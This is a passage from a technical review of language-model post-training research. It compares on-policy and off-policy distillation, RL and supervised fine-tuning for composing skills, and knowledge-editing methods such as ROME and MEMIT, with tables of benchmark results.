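On-policy data didn't prevent forgetting either. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the rollouts, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. With forward KL, target accuracy was about the same at both rates, so the students could learn the task without forgetting much. Across six learning rates on Countdown, the teacher's rollouts caused slightly less forgetting than the student's in nearly every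 matched comparison.

### Where on-policy rollouts helped

The researchers then gave the Countdown students problems with four numbers from 1 to 10, without further training. On-policy rollouts now helped under both KL directions. At the lower learning rate, students trained on text at the student's end of the range scored 10–15% higher than those trained on text at the teacher's end. This held for a single attempt and for the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The Qwen students, with one seed, showed the same trend.

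Compounding errors should matter most on this kind of variant, since a fourth number adds a step and more ways to go wrong. But the experiment doesn't establish that compounding errors are the cause, and it didn't test any rule changes. On-policy data may also help for another reason, such as showing the student more failed attempts.

The advantage did not reliably last through later RL. The researchers trained the distilled Llama students with RL on another version of Countdown, with four numbers as large as 75. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower rate improved quickly, but their rewards later collapsed. The students that had learned off-policy reached the best final rewards, even though they began near 0%. These rewards were measured during training, not on fresh problems. Because RL trained the students on four-number problems, those problems were no longer an unseen variant.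 The result therefore shows which student is the better starting point for RL, but it is little evidence about performance on unseen variants.

In this comparison, the claim that on-policy data helps with harder instances therefore holds, at least before further training, but the claim about forgetting does not. The comparison is only a mild test of compounding errors, though. No student had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and the Llama teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. In a further experiment with mathematics solutions averaging 622 tokens, a student trained with reverse KL on its own rollouts did best. That experiment had one run per condition and picked each run's best checkpoint by its test score, so it only weakly suggests that on-policy data matters more in long attempts. Because all the students learned by distillation, the study can't show how much of RL's advantage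 over SFT comes from on-policy data and how much from the reward.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

The result on forgetting conflicts with *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compared RL with SFT. According to *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026), *RL's Razor* attributes SFT's forgetting to off-policy data. It also finds that forgetting increases with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the starting model.

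Both findings could be right. A high learning rate can move a model far from where it started, and so can training on text the model would never have written. If that distance causes forgetting, a developer could limit forgetting by using on-policy data or a lower learning rate.

A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) supports part of this, showing that SFT on the same kind of data can be harmless or damaging. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, mild SFT on school mathematics raised the target score from 44.8% to 51.2% with almost no loss on two other benchmarks. Harsh SFT, with a high learning rate and five passes over the data, lowered the target score to 42.0% and the other two by an average of 6.4 points.

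Nie then used the damaged model as the teacher for on-policy distillation. The student beat its teacher on all three benchmarks and scored 46.6% on mathematics. Nie attributes this to the student getting useful local guidance from the teacher without reproducing its bad attempts. A simpler explanation is that the student moved only part of the way towards the teacher. That would account for the other two benchmarks, where the student scored between the teacher and the original model. It wouldn't account for the mathematics score, which was 1.8 points above the original model's, but a gain that small in a single run isn't reliable.

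Distance alone may not explain forgetting. The harshly trained model and the student had moved almost equally far by Nie's main measure, but the student lost only 1.6 points. The measure compares the words in the models' texts, so it may miss other differences.

### A model that teaches itself

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for on-policy data in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. In their method, one model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given a worked example or a relevant text along with the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its predictions at each token towards the teacher's.

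The test of the method on new facts used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not seen. It included both direct questions and indirect ones whose answers depend on the new facts, such as which countries needed international aid that year. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
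|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0 | 0 |
| Continued training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on question–answer pairs | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Correct article supplied in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation almost matched a model that had the article in its context. Training on the articles themselves did very badly, but it is a poor stand-in for how a model ordinarily learns facts, since pretraining data usually includes a well-known fact many times, in many forms.

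The table doesn't show that on-policy data made the difference. Self-distillation changes both where the answers come from and what the student learns from at each token. The researchers separated the effects of these changes only on another task, choosing the right call to a software tool. There, a student trained on fixed answers from the same teacher did better than one trained with ordinary SFT but worse than one trained on its own attempts. This is good evidence for on-policy data on that task, but nobody ran the same check for the indirect questions. The researchers also report that forward KL worked best in practice, although their theory called for reverse KL, which agrees with the controlled comparison.

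In tests on three new skills, self-distillation also caused less forgetting than SFT. But the researchers chose each method's settings only by its score on the new task, without considering forgetting. SFT might have forgotten less with a lower learning rate.

Model size also mattered. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this trend to the teacher, because a small model learns too little from an example in its prompt. That explanation doesn't apply to the small students in the controlled comparison by Piskorz and colleagues, which had separate, stronger teachers. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, the trend doesn't show that those students were too small to benefit from on-policy data.

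### Rewriting outside answers in the student's style

On-policy training may help mainly because the text resembles what the student would write anyway. If so, a developer could rewrite an expert's answers that way once and then use ordinary SFT. Karan and colleagues tried this. The student model sees the expert's solution in its prompt and writes its own version. The algorithm then repeatedly cuts this version at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It tends to keep endings that the model would have been likely to write without seeing the expert's solution.

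The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B after training on the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. AMC and GSM8K are other math tests, and the last column gives the average score on three tests in other subjects.

| Method | MATH, levels 3–5 | AMC | GSM8K | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 31.5 | 13.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 24.3 | 10.0 | 45.5 | 38.9 |
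| Self-distillation | 26.7 | 8.4 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| RL (GRPO) | 45.7 | 24.9 | 80.8 | 41.4 |
| SFT on rewritten solutions | 49.5 | 27.7 | 78.2 | 42.0 |

Measured against the RL-trained model, the recovered share for the rewritten solutions is 1.27 on the MATH problems, 1.24 on AMC and 0.89 on GSM8K. This training used no fresh rollouts from the student. Self-distillation used them and ended below the original model on all three mathematics tests, so on-policy data was neither necessary nor sufficient here.

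The researchers report an even larger lead on MATH500, but some of its problems may have been in the training data. They trained on 8,230 MATH problems, and MATH's training split has only about 7,500, so some must have come from the test split, which is also the source of MATH500.

They also repeated one of Shenfeld and colleagues' comparisons, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and chemistry questions from the same collection. Self-distillation and SFT on expert solutions both scored 61.8%, so self-distillation's earlier four-point advantage did not reappear, although it still caused less forgetting. SFT on the rewritten solutions scored 66.0%.

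Asking the model to restate each solution once, without the repeated rewriting, gave only 61.3%, so rewording alone doesn't explain the gain. Solutions rewritten for a different model, Olmo, also worked very badly when used to train Qwen. Both results suggest that the text has to be probable under the particular model being trained.

### Teachers that share the student's origin

The same idea applies to teachers. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trained every student on its own rollouts with reverse KL and varied the teacher. A same-origin teacher comes from the same base model as the student and is typically a copy of the student after further RL. A cross-origin teacher comes from a different base model.

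In a same-origin pair, the student is a model before RL and the teacher is the same model after RL. Distillation is meant to transfer the difference to the student, so the pair is close to a direct test of whether an outside update can match training. Li and colleagues trained students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on English mathematics problems. With same-origin teachers, the students came close to the teacher's scores on those problems, on Chinese ones, and on chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. They also came close in coding, although their training included no coding problems.

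Cross-origin teachers helped mainly with English mathematics. With the cross-origin teacher, the 7-billion-parameter student barely improved on chained problems and ended up much weaker than with the same-origin teacher, even though the cross-origin teacher was larger and more accurate. Li and colleagues present most of these results as curves, so a precise recovered share isn't available.

The students copied their teachers' weaknesses too. One same-origin teacher was good at mathematics but worse than its student at science. Distilling from it lowered the student's science score, whether the training prompts were about mathematics or science. This is further evidence of matching, since the student moved towards the teacher even where that made it worse.

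Li and colleagues attribute the effect of origin to how similar the two models' predictions are. They measured how many of the teacher's 16 most likely next tokens were also among the student's 16. The overlap started higher for same-origin pairs and rose during training, while for cross-origin pairs it stayed flat or fell. Shared origin also mattered more than the choice of problems. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter student learned mathematics from a cross-origin teacher, while it learned science and instruction following from a same-origin teacher that was also strong at mathematics. Giving the cross-origin teacher a larger share of the prompts lowered the student's mathematics scores.

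The cross-origin students also learned from their own attempts, so on-policy data alone did not give them broad transfer. It is less clear whether the same-origin students needed on-policy data, because the comparison includes no students that learned from the same teachers' finished answers.

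## Can copied solutions teach a model to combine skills?

Combining familiar skills in a new way is probably the hardest test that researchers commonly set on unseen variants. Examples include the chained problems that Li and colleagues gave their students and questions that link an edited fact to an older one. No training set can cover all the combinations. With 25 functions there are 625 ordered pairs, 15,625 triples and 390,625 chains of four. Errors also accumulate along a chain. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 81% of pairs and 66% of chains of four, even if it combined the steps perfectly.

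By that calculation, a model that scores about 81% on pairs is combining skills as well as its accuracy on each skill allows. If it scores 20%, it has the skills but isn't combining them.

### Functions with meaningless names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a task in which they controlled which skills the model had. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Suppose f removes adjacent repeated letters and g reverses a string. Then f("tihess") is "tihes", and g(f("tihess")) is "sehit". The depth of a chain is the number of functions in it.

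Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned all 25 functions individually. It wrote solutions with the function definitions in its prompts. The researchers then removed the definitions and fine-tuned it on about 116,000 correct solutions, so it had to memorise what each function name meant. In the second stage, it practised on some of the functions, and the researchers tested whether it could combine the others, which it had never seen together.

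RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs, far short of 81%, and was close to zero at greater depths. RL on pairs gave 64% accuracy on new pairs, 27% at depth three and about 15% at depth four, although the model was never trained on a chain longer than two.

The comparison method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same pairs, which trains the model on its own filtered answers. Over several rounds, with each improved model writing the next batch, the method reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% at depth three.

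A language model classified the errors on problems of depth three. After fine-tuning on filtered answers, more than half of the responses ignored part of the chain, and most of the rest misread its structure. After RL on pairs, no response ignored the chain. The RL-trained model solved 28% of the problems, and in 55% of responses it followed the chain correctly but made a mistake inside a single function.

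Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL is an important ingredient in learning to combine skills. Their experiment shows less about copied solutions than it seems to, because both methods train the model on the task. They differ in that RL also makes the model's failed attempts less probable and draws new attempts before every update.

The difference could matter a lot here because a wrong method sometimes gives the right string. "nar" has no repeated letters, so a solution to g(f("nar")) that ignores f still gives "ran". The filter keeps that solution, and fine-tuning teaches the model to skip a function. RL rewards the same shortcut on "nar", but penalises it on "tihess" whenever another attempt in the group succeeds. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though it fits the errors they found.

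A direct test of copying would fine-tune the first-stage model on correct solutions that follow the whole chain, written by the model that had learned pairs through RL. Hou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such solutions carried over much of what RL had taught in mathematics, but Yuan's experiment did not train a model this way.

The skill carried over to a different task. The researchers taught some models both the string functions and the basics of the arithmetic game Countdown, then gave them RL on strings alone. On Countdown problems with three numbers, accuracy was about 17% without RL, 20% after RL on single functions and 35% after RL on single functions and pairs. A model that had the same RL but hadn't been taught the basics of Countdown failed completely. RL on strings seems to have taught a general habit of carrying one result into the next step, which helped only if the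 model had already learned the steps.

### Seen and unseen combinations

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing copied solutions in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, which used the same Llama model and 24 of the same functions. They added ten routing rules, which determine what each step receives. For example, one rule passes on the result of the first step, while another joins the results of the first two. SFT used worked solutions to whole chains. The prompts never included the definitions, so these solutions gave the model information it could not have found through its own attempts. RL then continued from the SFT checkpoint, rewarding only the final string.

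The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the recovered share of SFT alone, assuming the untouched model scores zero, which should be nearly true when the names are meaningless. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which all training was at depth three.

| Combinations in the test | SFT | SFT, then RL | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth two, seen | 91 | 99 | 0.92 |
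| Depth three, seen | 83 | 98 | 0.85 |
| Depth two, unseen | 30 | 67 | 0.45 |
| Depth three, unseen | 22 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Depth four, unseen | 4.8 | 42.6 | 0.11 |

Copied solutions account for most of what the full procedure achieved on combinations from training, but less than half on new combinations and about a ninth at a depth greater than in training. In a broader test of models trained only at depth three, RL added an average of 40.3 points on unseen combinations of various depths. It also added 43.7 points on single functions, which had not appeared alone in either stage.

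RL had one advantage that the table doesn't show. For the first four rows, Kong and colleagues divided about 131,000 training combinations into two parts, so RL apparently practised combinations that the SFT solutions didn't cover. In a further experiment, scores on unseen combinations were lowest when SFT had already covered everything in the RL data, and highest when the two sets didn't overlap. Some of RL's gain on new combinations may therefore come from practice on more combinations. Continuing SFT with worked solutions to the RL set would show how much, but none of the conditions included this.

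Extra training alone does not explain the gain. Starting from the same SFT model, 300 steps of RL on single functions raised accuracy at depth four from 4.8% to 14.8%, while 300 steps on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. The researchers also removed a third of the functions from the RL data. Adding them back as single-function problems helped little on deep chains, but adding them back inside chains recovered most of the lost accuracy.

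The copied solutions also limited what RL could do later. When four functions were missing from the SFT data, the model scored 15% on unseen chains of three after SFT, and RL raised this to 36%. With all the functions present, RL raised the score from 22% to 55%. Scores on seen combinations were almost the same in both cases, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the difference.

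### Supervised training on many combinations

In at least one setting, a model trained on given answers learned to combine skills in ways it had not seen. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that learned operations on sequences of digits by supervised training alone. It trained on 100,000 examples of single skills, then on 500,000 examples that used one, two or three skills. Excluding one skill that it had overfitted, the model generalised well to combinations of three that were left out of the training data. The experiment has no RL model for comparison, and operations on digits may be easier to learn than string functions with ten ways of routing results.

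Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out sequences of operations on data structures such as arrays and search trees. A program wrote out every step of the solutions used for SFT. The SFT model did well on problems of the size it was trained on, but its performance dropped sharply on larger ones, where the RL model's performance dropped less.

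These solutions were correct and complete, but the program filled in a fixed template for each operation, so they had almost no variety. Hou and colleagues found that varied solutions helped a student most. The result with templates is good evidence against copying a fixed procedure, but weaker evidence against copying from a model that solves problems in several ways. The students of Li and colleagues learned from such models and came close to their teachers on chained problems when student and teacher shared an origin.

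### Does RL need to see a combination first?

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a case in which RL did not teach a model to combine skills at all. In *Select and Improve*, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, written as symbols whose meanings change between problems. In some problems, the model must find the result of a series of operations. In others, it is given the result and must find the starting number. A combined problem links several of these, and the model needs the answer to one part to solve the next.

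Two versions of the model went through SFT on single problems with two to five steps, and one of them also saw two-part combinations. Both then had RL on combinations of three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part combinations improved substantially, but the other didn't improve, even though it had learned the separate skills. The researchers conclude that RL extends an existing ability to combine skills but "does not learn composition from scratch", and they note that this is in tension with Yuan's result, where the first stage contained only single functions.

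A formula that Kong and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule helps to explain how both results could occur. Let E stand for a useful event in a rollout, such as passing the first answer correctly to the second part, and let R = 1 mean that the rollout earns the reward. Then

$$\Pr(E\mid R=1)-\Pr(E)=\frac{\Pr(E)\,\big(1-\Pr(E)\big)\,\Delta}{\Pr(R=1)}$$

where Δ is the success rate of rollouts that contain E minus the success rate of those that don't. The left side says how much more common E is among rewarded rollouts than among all of them, and so how strongly the reward favours it.

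Suppose a model combines the parts correctly in 10% of rollouts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 5% of the rest. The overall success rate is 10.5%, and the formula gives an increase of 47 points, from 10% of all rollouts to 57% of rewarded ones. This gives RL a clear signal. The increase is zero if the model never combines the parts, because Pr(E) is then zero, or if combining them doesn't improve the chance of a reward.

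The two studies differ on both points. Yuan's RL began with pairs, many of which the first-stage model could already solve given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy's RL began with chains of three to five parts, and a model that had never seen two parts linked would rarely get a whole chain right. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with another set of string functions. RL applied directly to chains of four stayed below 3%. A supervised warm-up on combinations reached about 40%, and RL after the warm-up reached about 50%, with half the token budget of the direct run.

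The reward in the arithmetic task is also less informative. The task has only eleven possible answers, so a random guess is right about 9% of the time, and a group of eight guesses has a 53% chance of including at least one correct answer. RL would therefore often reinforce faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. A random guess at a transformed string almost never succeeds, although shortcuts such as the one for "nar" sometimes do.

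Several other differences could have contributed:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
| First-stage examples | 116,000, two passes | 2,048, twenty passes |
| RL problems | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Rollouts per problem | 16 | 8 |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | none | 0.05 |

Most of these would make it harder for the smaller model to find a new behaviour. Krishnamurthy and colleagues got similar results on their main task when they varied the group size and the penalty, but they didn't try removing the penalty or run these checks on combined problems.

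Pretraining may also matter. Yuan's chains look like nested Python calls, which must have been very common in Llama's pretraining data, and fine-tuning on 116,000 single calls may have trained it to handle only one function. RL on pairs would then partly restore an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed, as it restored lost accuracy in the card game. The linked arithmetic problems have no such familiar form.

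The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to run RL on two-part arithmetic problems, starting from the version trained only on single problems. If it improved, the starting depth would be the likely cause. For now, the two studies support only the claim that RL can teach combination without examples when the model already succeeds occasionally and the reward distinguishes those successes from luck. Where these conditions fail, a few copied solutions may make training on the task possible.

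### Where training itself brings no gain

RL on separate skills often fails to teach a model to combine them. He and colleagues compared RL on single operations with RL on sequences of operations, using the same number of training steps. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might start with that insertion, then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

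Training on single operations improved those operations but helped little with sequences. Training on sequences improved both. The pattern was clearest in a task where the solution splits into branches and later merges their results. Every model was almost perfect on that task's single operations, but the model trained only on single operations quickly fell to nearly zero as the combined problems grew.

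He and colleagues attribute this partly to compounding errors. They also point out that later steps start from states that single-step problems may never contain. The same drift occurs in imitation learning, but here it arises under RL because each training problem ends after one step.

In ordinary mathematics, models can often combine skills before anyone trains them to. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained by RL on single problems solved 40% of chains of three problems. When the RL data included linked pairs of problems, it solved 69%. The same change raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 58% to 78%. We can compare the gains from an outside update with these.

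On other tests, RL itself produces little or no gain to match. *OMEGA* (2025) used mathematical problems designed to separate different kinds of generalisation. RL on individual skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy after RL stayed near zero in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for combining skills in programming. After RL, a model that wrote simulations of moving objects passed 60–70% of tests on new pairs of features, compared with almost none before. Its pass rate still stayed near zero when the motion was of a qualitatively new kind. The researchers suggest that a programmer can combine two features by merging their code, whereas combining two mathematical skills may require a new idea.

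If training brings no gain on a variant, the share of that gain an outside update recovers has no useful meaning, but the update can still succeed. In Krishnamurthy's arithmetic task, one model learned only to reason backwards from the result. On longer problems that required working forwards, it scored 11.9% before RL and 11.6% after, little better than guessing. A model given worked solutions of both kinds scored 64.3% on those problems before any RL. The copied solutions taught a method the first model had not learned through RL, so on such variants the update has to be judged by whether the model's answers are correct.

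## Do edits to stored facts reach their consequences?

Questions that require a model to combine an edited fact with an older one are a hard test, because the editor computes the weight change directly from a single sentence and the model gets no examples of how to use the new fact.

Editing methods represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the test set that Ye and colleagues used includes (Spike Hughes, originates from, London), a fact about a musician. The edit replaces London with Philadelphia.

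### How ROME changes one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the basis of many later editing methods. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. ROME changes one weight matrix in one MLP.

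Meng and colleagues chose the layer using causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, such as one about the location of the Space Needle, and stored every activation. They then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one stored activation each time and measuring how much of the lost probability came back.

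Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

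*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported that the layer identified by tracing isn't always the best one to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found that tracing closely predicted which layers were good to edit in one model (a rank correlation of 0.98) but not in another (0.33).

The edited matrix W multiplies a key vector k to give a value vector Wk. The key consists of the MLP's intermediate activations at the last token of the subject's name. ROME averages the key over 50 short random prefixes to get k\*, so that the edit will work in different contexts.

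Gradient descent then finds the target value, v\*. The program replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector until the model completes "Spike Hughes originates from" with "Philadelphia". A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Spike Hughes is a", to protect the rest of what it knows about him. No weights change at this stage. The new matrix comes from a formula:

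$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

C summarises how keys vary in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*, and of all matrices that do this, it changes the values of other keys least. The added term is a column times a row, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update, but it is computed from a formula instead of learned through training.

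The formula also gives the effect on any other key k:

$$\hat Wk - Wk = (v_*-Wk_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for Hughes's own key and close to 0 for a sufficiently different key. Another musician whose key gives a fraction of 0.1 receives a tenth of the change.

### Many edits at once

MEMIT, a later method from the same group, writes many facts at once and spreads each over several layers. As Ye and colleagues describe it, MEMIT first finds, for each fact, the activation that the last token of the subject should have at L, the highest of the chosen layers. It then works upwards from the lowest layer. At each layer l, it writes the remaining difference between the current and target activations, divided by L − l + 1. With four layers, it writes a quarter of the difference, then a third of what remains, then half, then all of it, so each layer contributes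 an equal share.

Within a layer, the weight change for the whole batch is

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\left(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of K₁ are the new subjects' keys, and R contains the differences between the wanted values and the current ones. C₀ corresponds to C, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much the old facts count. ROME forces an exact match, but for a single fact with key k, MEMIT's formula applies only a fraction a/(1+a) of the wanted change, where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. If a is 4, the layer gets 80% of the change. Raising λ lowers a, which protects the old facts but applies less of the change for the new one.

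When developers apply edits one after another, small disturbances to old facts add up. AlphaEdit addresses this by restricting edits to the null space of the old facts' keys, which contains the weight changes Δ that leave the value for each key k unchanged (Δk = 0). *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on sequences of false facts. With Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 92% of edited questions and 82% of paraphrases, compared with 65% on both for MEMIT. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, still fell as the edits accumulated.

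The constraint protects other facts, but it doesn't spread the new fact to its consequences.

### Paraphrases and constrained fine-tuning

Ye and colleagues' test set shows what researchers check after an edit:

| Test | Prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question | Spike Hughes originates from | Philadelphia |
| Paraphrase | Spike Hughes is native to | Philadelphia |
| Unrelated fact, other subject | Max Mosley originates from | London |
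| Unrelated fact, same subject | The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician |
| Consequence | What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from? | Cheesesteaks |

Early studies mostly used the first three. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts, and compared ROME with ordinary and constrained fine-tuning on the sentence that states the new fact. Both kinds of fine-tuning changed one layer, but the constrained kind also limited how far any weight could move.

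Park and Jo repeated the comparison with constrained fine-tuning on LLaDA, a masked diffusion model. This kind of model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The table shows percentages on CounterFact.

| Model and method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated fact, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, untouched | 22 | 25 | 78 |
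| Fine-tuning | 100 | 88 | 40 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99 | 49 | 70 |
| ROME | 100 | 96 | 75 |
| LLaDA, untouched | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99 | 28 | 22 |
| MEMIT | 91 | 56 | 19 |
| MEMIT, corrected | 95 | 64 | 18 |

The scores for the two models aren't comparable, because an edit to GPT-2 XL counts as successful if the new object is more probable than the old one, while LLaDA has to write the new object. In both models, editing carried over to paraphrases about twice as well as constrained fine-tuning did, and the two methods had similar effects on other subjects. Park and Jo tried several strengths of the constraint and reported the best, so a poorly chosen strength probably doesn't explain the difference.

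This is evidence that an outside update can reach reworded prompts, which are one kind of unseen variant. It is weaker evidence that editing is better than SFT in general, because the fine-tuned models saw only one wording of each fact, and SFT on a single fixed prompt also did badly in the card game. Neither comparison includes a model fine-tuned on several wordings. Meng and colleagues' fine-tuning without the constraint reached 88% on paraphrases, so the constraint seems to account for much of the drop in paraphrase accuracy, but the unconstrained fine-tuning also spread the new answer to other subjects.

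MEMIT fits its target while every answer token is masked, but a diffusion model writing a long name also predicts tokens from half-finished answers, a variant the edit was not fitted on. For four-token answers, LLaDA produced the complete new object in 26.5% of cases. The correction in the last row raised this to 73% by also fitting the target on half-finished answers and using more optimisation steps.

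### The ripple effects of an edit

The finding that edits fail to reach their consequences comes mainly from two benchmarks published in 2023. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built one of them, RippleEdits, from the database Wikidata in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It contains 2,000 recently added facts and 2,000 false ones, half of them about popular subjects, with 19 to 27 test questions per edit on average.

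In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. It logically follows that Prince is a sibling of Carminowe, so the edited model should give that answer too. It should also correctly answer questions that take two steps. The edited fact is the first step in finding the profession of Prince's sibling, and the second step in finding the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Other questions check that the edit works when Prince is called by his other names, and that other facts, such as who his mother is, stay the same.

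Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that worked on the edited question, and only test questions where the model knew the relevant facts before the edit. The table shows the percentage of these questions that GPT-2 XL answered correctly. MEND, the third editor, uses a separate network that turns the gradient from one example into a weight change.

| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
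| Logical consequence | 39 | 27 | 29 |
| Edited fact is the first step | 17 | 38 | 35 |
| Edited fact is the second step | 14 | 38 | 39 |
| Other facts about the same subject | 34 | 38 | 39 |

The last row is the most worrying because the untouched model had answered all of those questions correctly, so editing one fact about a subject made more than 60% of the answers about its other facts wrong. Logical consequences were especially hard for well-known subjects, perhaps because they have many more related facts to change. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

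Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME. The models still gave the old answer in only 20% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, they described the answer as unknown, named something else or produced unrelated text.

An unedited LLaMA whose prompt began with "Imagine that" and the new fact scored 29 points higher on average than LLaMA edited with ROME. GPT-3, tested only with the prompt method, averaged between 78% and 90% on the three groups of facts. Even so, it got only about a third of the logical consequences right in two of the groups, partly because it often declined to answer. A model can thus miss consequences of a fact stated in its prompt, so a perfect score is too strict a standard for an edit.

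Newer models have the same difficulty. Park and Jo used MEMIT to edit 100 RippleEdits facts about popular subjects in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Among edits that worked, Llama got 19% of the logical consequences right and Qwen got 6%. When the edited fact was the first step in reaching an answer, Llama got 45% right and Qwen got 39%. Only 44% of the Llama edits had worked, compared with 99% for Qwen, so the two models' scores cover different facts.

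The other benchmark, *MQuAKE* (2023), uses longer chains. As *PokeMQA* (2023) describes it, each question takes two to four steps and depends on one or more edits, which are either false facts or real changes over time. When the edits were real changes, GPT-J answered questions about the edited facts almost perfectly with every method except fine-tuning. It did much worse on the multi-step questions than before editing. Results dropped further when the researchers applied the edits for hundreds or thousands of questions at once.

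*MQuAKE* also reports that the edited models did substantially better when they wrote out their reasoning. Ye and colleagues studied the same issue three years later.

### "This subject, therefore this answer"

Ye and colleagues measured how a MEMIT edit affects other facts about the same subject. They checked how often the new object was more probable than the correct answer, for example "Philadelphia" rather than "musician" when the prompt was about Hughes's profession. They also tested the same relation with other subjects, such as where Max Mosley comes from.

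| Model | Same subject, other relation: before → after | Other subject, same relation: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 73% | 10% → 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% → 70% | 16% → 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6% → 75% | 14% → 19% |

Most of the errors about other subjects were there before the edit, which added only 5 to 8 points, compared with about 70 for the same subject. These figures compare the probabilities of two answers, so the model might not write "Philadelphia" as Hughes's profession, because a third answer could be more probable than either.

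The way the edit works explains the pattern. The model processes text from left to right, so the key at the end of "Spike Hughes" can't depend on later words such as "originates from". Words before the name, as in "The profession of Spike Hughes", can affect the key, but MEMIT, like ROME, averages over random prefixes so that the edit works whatever comes before the name. Both questions therefore produce nearly the same key and receive nearly the whole change.

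The change could still be harmless if the new value affected only questions about origin. But the optimisation rewards any vector that makes "Philadelphia" more probable after the edited prompt. The vector might store the new origin as a property that later layers use when it's relevant, or it might more crudely push the model towards "Philadelphia" whenever Hughes appears. Both fit the edited sentence, so this is an example of the non-identifiability problem. AlphaEdit's constraint wouldn't help much, because it can protect other subjects' keys but can't leave Hughes's own key unchanged.

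Different editors produce different shortcuts. After MEND edits, the new object beat the correct answer more often for other subjects with the same relation (50% to 84% of cases across the three models) than for the same subject (24% to 51%). MEND doesn't compute its change from the subject's key, so this fits the idea that the editing algorithm determines the shortcut.

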